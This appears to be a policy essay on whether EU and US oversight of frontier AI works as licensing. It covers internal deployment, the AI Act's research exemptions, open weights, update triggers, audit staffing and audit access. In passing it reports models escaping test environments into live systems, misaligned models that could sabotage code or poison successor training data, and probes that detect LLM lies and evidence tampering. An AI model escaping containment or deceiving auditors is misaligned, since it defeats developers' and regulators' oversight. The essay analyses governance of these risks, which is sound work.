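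This is how compliance regulation normally works. Something went wrong, the regulator asked about it, found the answers inadequate, asked again and is now considering a formal case. Four months after the Commission gained its powers, it had opened no proceedings, and neither company had needed its approval to keep selling models. The office is not vetting models in advance, since it hears about incidents from journalists.

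One remark by Virkkunen suggests otherwise. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports Virkkunen as saying that developers' warnings about their own technology might be marketing, but that a company which calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. This was an opinion and has no legal force. But signatories of the Code have to send the AI Office a frank report on each model's risks. If they expect the Office to read "dangerous" as "do not release", some may hold a model back, and others will write a milder report. Signatories lose much less by softening a report than by holding back a model, so softening is probably the more likely reaction, and it would make the reports worse.

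The AI Office is also too small to clear every release, even informally. Before enforcement started, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. It has hired more people since, but the same staff also have to run investigations. About ten companies make the most advanced models, and some release new ones every few months. If developers were waiting for the Office's agreement, a queue would soon form and they would complain.

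### What would show a de facto licence

The UK is a useful comparison because it has similar data protection law but no AI Act. Teichmann describes its approach to AI as context-driven. GovAI could repeat its study for releases after August 2026 and look at models above 10^25 operations separately. If companies began to launch those models later in the EU than in the UK, while smaller models reached both at the same time, the AI Act's systemic-risk rules would be the most likely cause. This comparison would understate the effect if companies treat Europe as a single market and delay both launches.

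A delay would show only that the rules slow companies down. To show that companies wait for permission, an observer would need to know what happened between the company and the Office before the launch. The Commission could help by publishing, after each launch, the dates when it received the model report and when the model went on sale. A gap of a few days would suggest that the company had only filed its paperwork. If the gap were regularly six weeks, and the launch came soon after the Office's last question, that would look a lot like approval. Internal launch checklists would be even better evidence, if a lawsuit or a whistleblower made them public.

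Meta is worth watching because it has not signed the Code. If it released a new systemic-risk model in the EU without talking to the Office first and received only a list of questions, other companies would learn that they could do the same. If the Commission instead ordered the model off the market within days, and Meta's rivals then began checking with the Office before their own launches, the threat of removal would be credible enough to count as a licence, much as the action against Fable was for OpenAI in June.

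The OpenAI and Anthropic cases could also end in settlements that work as licences, because the Commission can make a provider's commitments binding. If the companies promise to contain their test agents better and report incidents faster, they will have accepted stricter compliance rules. But if either promises not to release its next model until the Office is satisfied with its safeguards, that company will need the Office's permission, and the Commission will have gained through negotiation a power that the Act does not give it.

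## Whether a check at release would come in time, and who could run it

A licence to release a model, whether it comes from a statute or a settlement with a regulator, takes effect when the developer is ready to sell the model. By then the company may have been using it internally for months. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public. It also cites a METR report from early 2026, which estimated that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

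Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that developed it, before or without public release. Staff use these models to write code, generate training data, test other models and debug training runs. An internal model may therefore have access that no customer's copy would have to the developer's weights, training pipeline and monitoring systems. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that a misaligned or hacked model could plant flaws in code, distort safety research or poison the data used to train its successor.

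### What a release licence would have missed

Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed in 2026 that models had escaped test environments, and that some of the models reached live outside systems. A release licence would not have applied to those tests. Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that OpenAI's own technical report gave the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face breach to an "internal-only research model". A model that its developer does not intend to sell would never come before a licensing authority.

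A long review could increase the risk from internal use. If every developer had to wait 90 days for a decision and kept using its new model in-house in the meantime, the internal lead would grow from two months to five. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months holds, the best internal model could then handle tasks about 2.6 times as long as the best public one, compared with 1.5 times today. Only the developer would have that advantage, and could use it to build the next model.

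A licence to train, like the first authorisation in Salvador's *Certified Safe*, would involve officials before the model existed. They could set security conditions and pause a training run. But whether an agent escapes a test environment depends on the tools it has, the network around it and flaws in other companies' software, and a company applying before training could tell officials little about any of these. The licence would therefore need conditions on test environments, which inspectors would have to check. A legislature could order those inspections without requiring a licence, but a licence would add the threat of losing permission to train, which a company would probably fear more than a fine.

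American state law already covers part of this period. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight, and to send the state a summary every quarter. New York's RAISE Act requires similar confidential summaries. Charnock and colleagues point out that SB 53 doesn't specify what a developer must disclose about internal models, and that outsiders can't easily check the reports.

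The duty to report incidents has a larger gap. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, note that the Hugging Face breach did not trigger mandatory reporting. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, and the breach began during an evaluation.

On the Commission's reading, the EU's duties apply throughout a model's life. Signatories of the Code of Practice must describe how they use a model in developing and testing other models, and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. But they write the model report when they are about to put the model on the market, so a research model that stays in-house may never have one.

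### The research exemption in the AI Act

Article 2 of the AI Act contains two exclusions for research. Paragraph 6 excludes models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Paragraph 8 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or goes into service. The Act still covers testing "in real world conditions", according to the text on ETO Agora, a database of AI laws. Lawyers disagree about whether these exclusions protect a developer that uses an unreleased model in-house, or that loses control of one during a test.

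Pistillo reads paragraph 6 narrowly. The Act's preamble separates scientific research from product-oriented research but defines neither, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from the EU's chemicals law. Under that law, scientific research means experiments under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production in a pilot plant. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model trained to lie so that researchers can study deception, but not an agent that improves the training of the company's next product.

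Pistillo admits that the analogy is imperfect. The Large Hadron Collider is pure science on an enormous scale, and a finding from pure research may end up in next year's model. Scientific research is also a broad category under the EU's data protection law, and includes privately funded work and technological development.

Paragraph 8 covers only what happens before a model goes into use, and Pistillo argues that ordinary work inside the company already counts as use. A model needs tools and permissions to do real work, so the company builds it into a system, and puts that system into service when staff start using it. Under the preamble, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider has built it into its own system and put that system into service. On this reading, the duties begin when staff in the EU start working with the model, even if nobody outside the company can buy it.

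This argument has weaknesses. The article on the Act's scope covers companies that place *models* on the market, but mentions putting into service only for *systems*. The preamble cannot override an article, and it also exempts some internal uses, although the Commission does not extend that exemption to models with systemic risk. A company whose staff and computers are all in California can also argue that it has put nothing into service in the EU.

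Even if Pistillo is right, testing comes before internal use, so the argument does not settle what happens when a model escapes during a test. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. Huijts, also a lawyer, writes in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that internal research models and testing before sale generally fall outside the Act. Four members of the European Parliament, including its lead negotiator on the Act, Brando Benifei, have complained that this leaves Europeans "unprotected".

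The Commission rejects the complaint. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it can enforce the Act "starting from the testing phase" if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. The Commission compares such a case to a virus escaping from a laboratory. It has already acted on this view. Constantin reports that its first requests for information asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

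For a model that the company has never sold or put to work, the lawyers' argument seems stronger. Paragraph 8 does not make the exclusion depend on a test's outcome. The Commission can point to the sentence on real-world testing, since an agent inside another company's servers is certainly in the real world, but that sentence fits a planned trial better than an accident. The developer's defence is much weaker if the escaped agent runs on a model that is already on sale, because the duties for that model have begun. Even if the Commission won in court, its power over a model in testing would begin only after an escape, so it could punish poor containment but couldn't require a check beforehand.

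### Weights that anyone can copy

For models with published weights, release is the right moment to check. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) recounts that Italy banned the Chinese chatbot app DeepSeek within 72 hours in January 2025, but anyone could still download the weights. Incident reporting also fails because developers cannot see what people do with downloaded copies, as Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's June 2026 plan for a federal law. Compliance rules depend heavily on what officials can learn and order after release, and both are very limited once weights are published. The case for approval is therefore stronger for these models than for any others.

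However, a licence only binds developers that the government can punish. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, says that open models come overwhelmingly from American and Chinese laboratories, so a European licence would do little to constrain their makers. An American licence would not constrain the Chinese laboratories.

Open models are also close behind closed ones. According to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which CEPS cites, the best closed model led the best open one by 3.3% on Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. CEPS puts the lag at about six months. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that in July developers ranked Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 above GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 on a blind coding leaderboard.

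People's votes on answers are a poor guide to dangerous abilities, so the time lag is probably more useful than the 3.3%. On METR's trend, a model six months behind the frontier handles tasks about a third as long. That is a large difference in ability, but if Washington refused to license a closed model, a comparable open one might appear abroad about six months later. The refusal might also slow open developers down, because they can train their own models on the answers of one that is on sale. Nobody has measured how much of their progress depends on such training.

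CEPS would put legal duties on platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where most people find open model weights. That would stop casual users, but CEPS accepts that copies also spread through mirrors and file-sharing networks, and someone planning an attack would look there. An agreement between the United States and China to check weights before publication would cover nearly all the leading open models, which neither country could do alone.

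### When an update is a new model

Developers change their models often, so a licensing law has to say which changes need a new approval. Under the EU's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model normally becomes its provider only if the change uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* notes that the maker of a model and the maker of a product built on it can each have duties.

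The one-third rule would work badly for a licence. Suppose a regulator has approved a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations. Another company could add up to 3 × 10^25 more without exceeding the one-third limit. That extra training would alone use three times the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

OpenAI's plan calls for "clear thresholds" for re-examining later versions but does not propose any. Charnock and colleagues find the problem even harder for internal models, which change through further training and new connections with no natural moment to report. They suggest a report after every significant change, and at least every 90 days. They also cite a proposal to require a new report whenever a change undermines the developer's safety case, its argument that the model is safe. For example, a company whose safety case relied on an agent having no internet access would have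 to report again before connecting it.

| What triggers a new review | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training above a set share | Large retraining runs | Cheap removal of safeguards; new tools |
| Higher scores on tests of dangerous abilities | Gains from any source | Abilities that the tests don't cover |
| New tools or permissions | An agent's first access to the internet | Retraining with the same access |
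| A change that breaks the safety case | Anything that undermines the company's argument | Changes that the company overlooks or hides |
| A fixed date | Slow, cumulative change | Sudden changes between dates |

A sensible rule would combine several of these triggers. But a licence that required approval for every change would also delay repairs, and a company that knew of a flaw in its model might wait until the next full review to fix it. Salvador's scheme avoids this by requiring only notice of safety repairs. A reporting rule can use a more sensitive trigger, because an unnecessary report does much less harm than an unnecessary wait.

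### Staff, money and the queue

In the United States, CAISI would probably run the check. Its budget is about $15 million, and Khan estimates that the June draft of the House bill implied about $100 million a year. Khan doesn't expect computing power to be the main difficulty, since testing a finished model takes much less of it than training one. The bigger costs are experts, whom AI companies can pay more, and computing facilities secure enough for classified work.

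The EU AI Office had about 125 staff in October, according to The New Indian Express, although an earlier count was 140. The Next Web reported in July that the unit evaluating the most advanced models had 36 people. In May, five members of the European Parliament told the Commission that the office's resources did not match its tasks.

A simple calculation shows what a licence would demand of such an office. The number of reviews under way at any time equals the number that start each year multiplied by the length of a review in years. Suppose ten companies each release a major model every three months, a review takes 90 days, and each review needs six examiners. (The staffing figure is invented; ten is roughly the number of companies that the Commission questioned about the safety of their most advanced models.)

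| Rule | Reviews a year | Under way at once | Examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for each major model | 40 | 10 | 60 |
| Licence for monthly updates too | 120 | 30 | 180 |
| One audit per company a year | 10 | 2.5 | 15 |

The yearly audit needs a quarter of the staff that licensing major models does, and a late audit doesn't delay any launch. It takes less work partly because auditors have an easier question to answer, whether the company did what it promised. But it finds problems more slowly, since a company that releases a model every three months could have three on sale before the auditor returned.

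Forty reviews a year is within reach. CAISI had done 40-odd voluntary assessments by May 2026, or around two a month. But it did not have to approve or refuse any of those models, and it could decide how deeply to examine them. An examiner who can block a launch will want more time, and the company will want reasons for the decision.

OpenAI's plan would require a CAISI evaluation before release but would not let CAISI block a model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Khan objects that the rule would be weakest when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a short extension instead. Khan also asks why the plan relies on private assessors, who would take years to train and certify. The federal government uses private assessors for cloud services because there are too many products for officials to check. There are only about five frontier developers in the United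 States, so officials could assess them directly, and no assessor would depend on a developer's fees. Private firms might still have to help if reviews of internal models and updates multiplied.

A European examiner may also have trouble getting access, because most of the models belong to American companies. By May 2026 the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos without getting access, and only Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model directly, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Since August the Commission has been able to demand access. But The New Indian Express reports that the EU's tests of Mythos took months after the US export control orders, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. If Europe required a licence, a US order could stop its examiners from reaching a decision,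 and the EU would then have to admit the model unexamined or keep it off the market.

### What an auditor needs

Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Goyal and colleagues use the case to ask how much access, data and computing power an audit requires.

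Researchers trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied each probe's size, its access to the audited model's internals and the number of queries it could make. They then tested how well the probes could estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups of people, using 1,650 small classifiers. They also tested whether the probes could spot a developer passing off a model's answer to one question as its answer to another, and whether they could detect lies told by four large language models.

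In the fairness audits, more questions and larger probes helped more than access to the model's internal workings. In the tests for swapped answers, access was decisive. In the tests for lies, most of the improvement came from the first internal layer the probe could read. On kinds of lies that the probes had not been trained on, deeper access to the model did not always help, but making the probe larger did. An auditor can therefore sometimes make up for limited access by asking more questions or using more computing power, but not when it suspects that the company is tampering with the evidence.

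The first two experiments used tiny models, and none of the three tested for weapons or escape, so a regulator can't use their figures to decide how large a team to hire. The result on tampering is still relevant to licensing, because an applicant whose launch depends on the outcome has more reason to tamper than a company facing a routine audit. Its examiner therefore needs deeper access to the model. Companies resist that access most because it exposes their trade secrets.

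Outsiders have already done useful work on internal models with small teams. Charnock and colleagues report that four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) let METR examine their strongest internal models for a joint risk assessment in 2026. Separately, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Both exercises examined models inside the companies, where a release licence would not have applied, and depended on the companies' consent.
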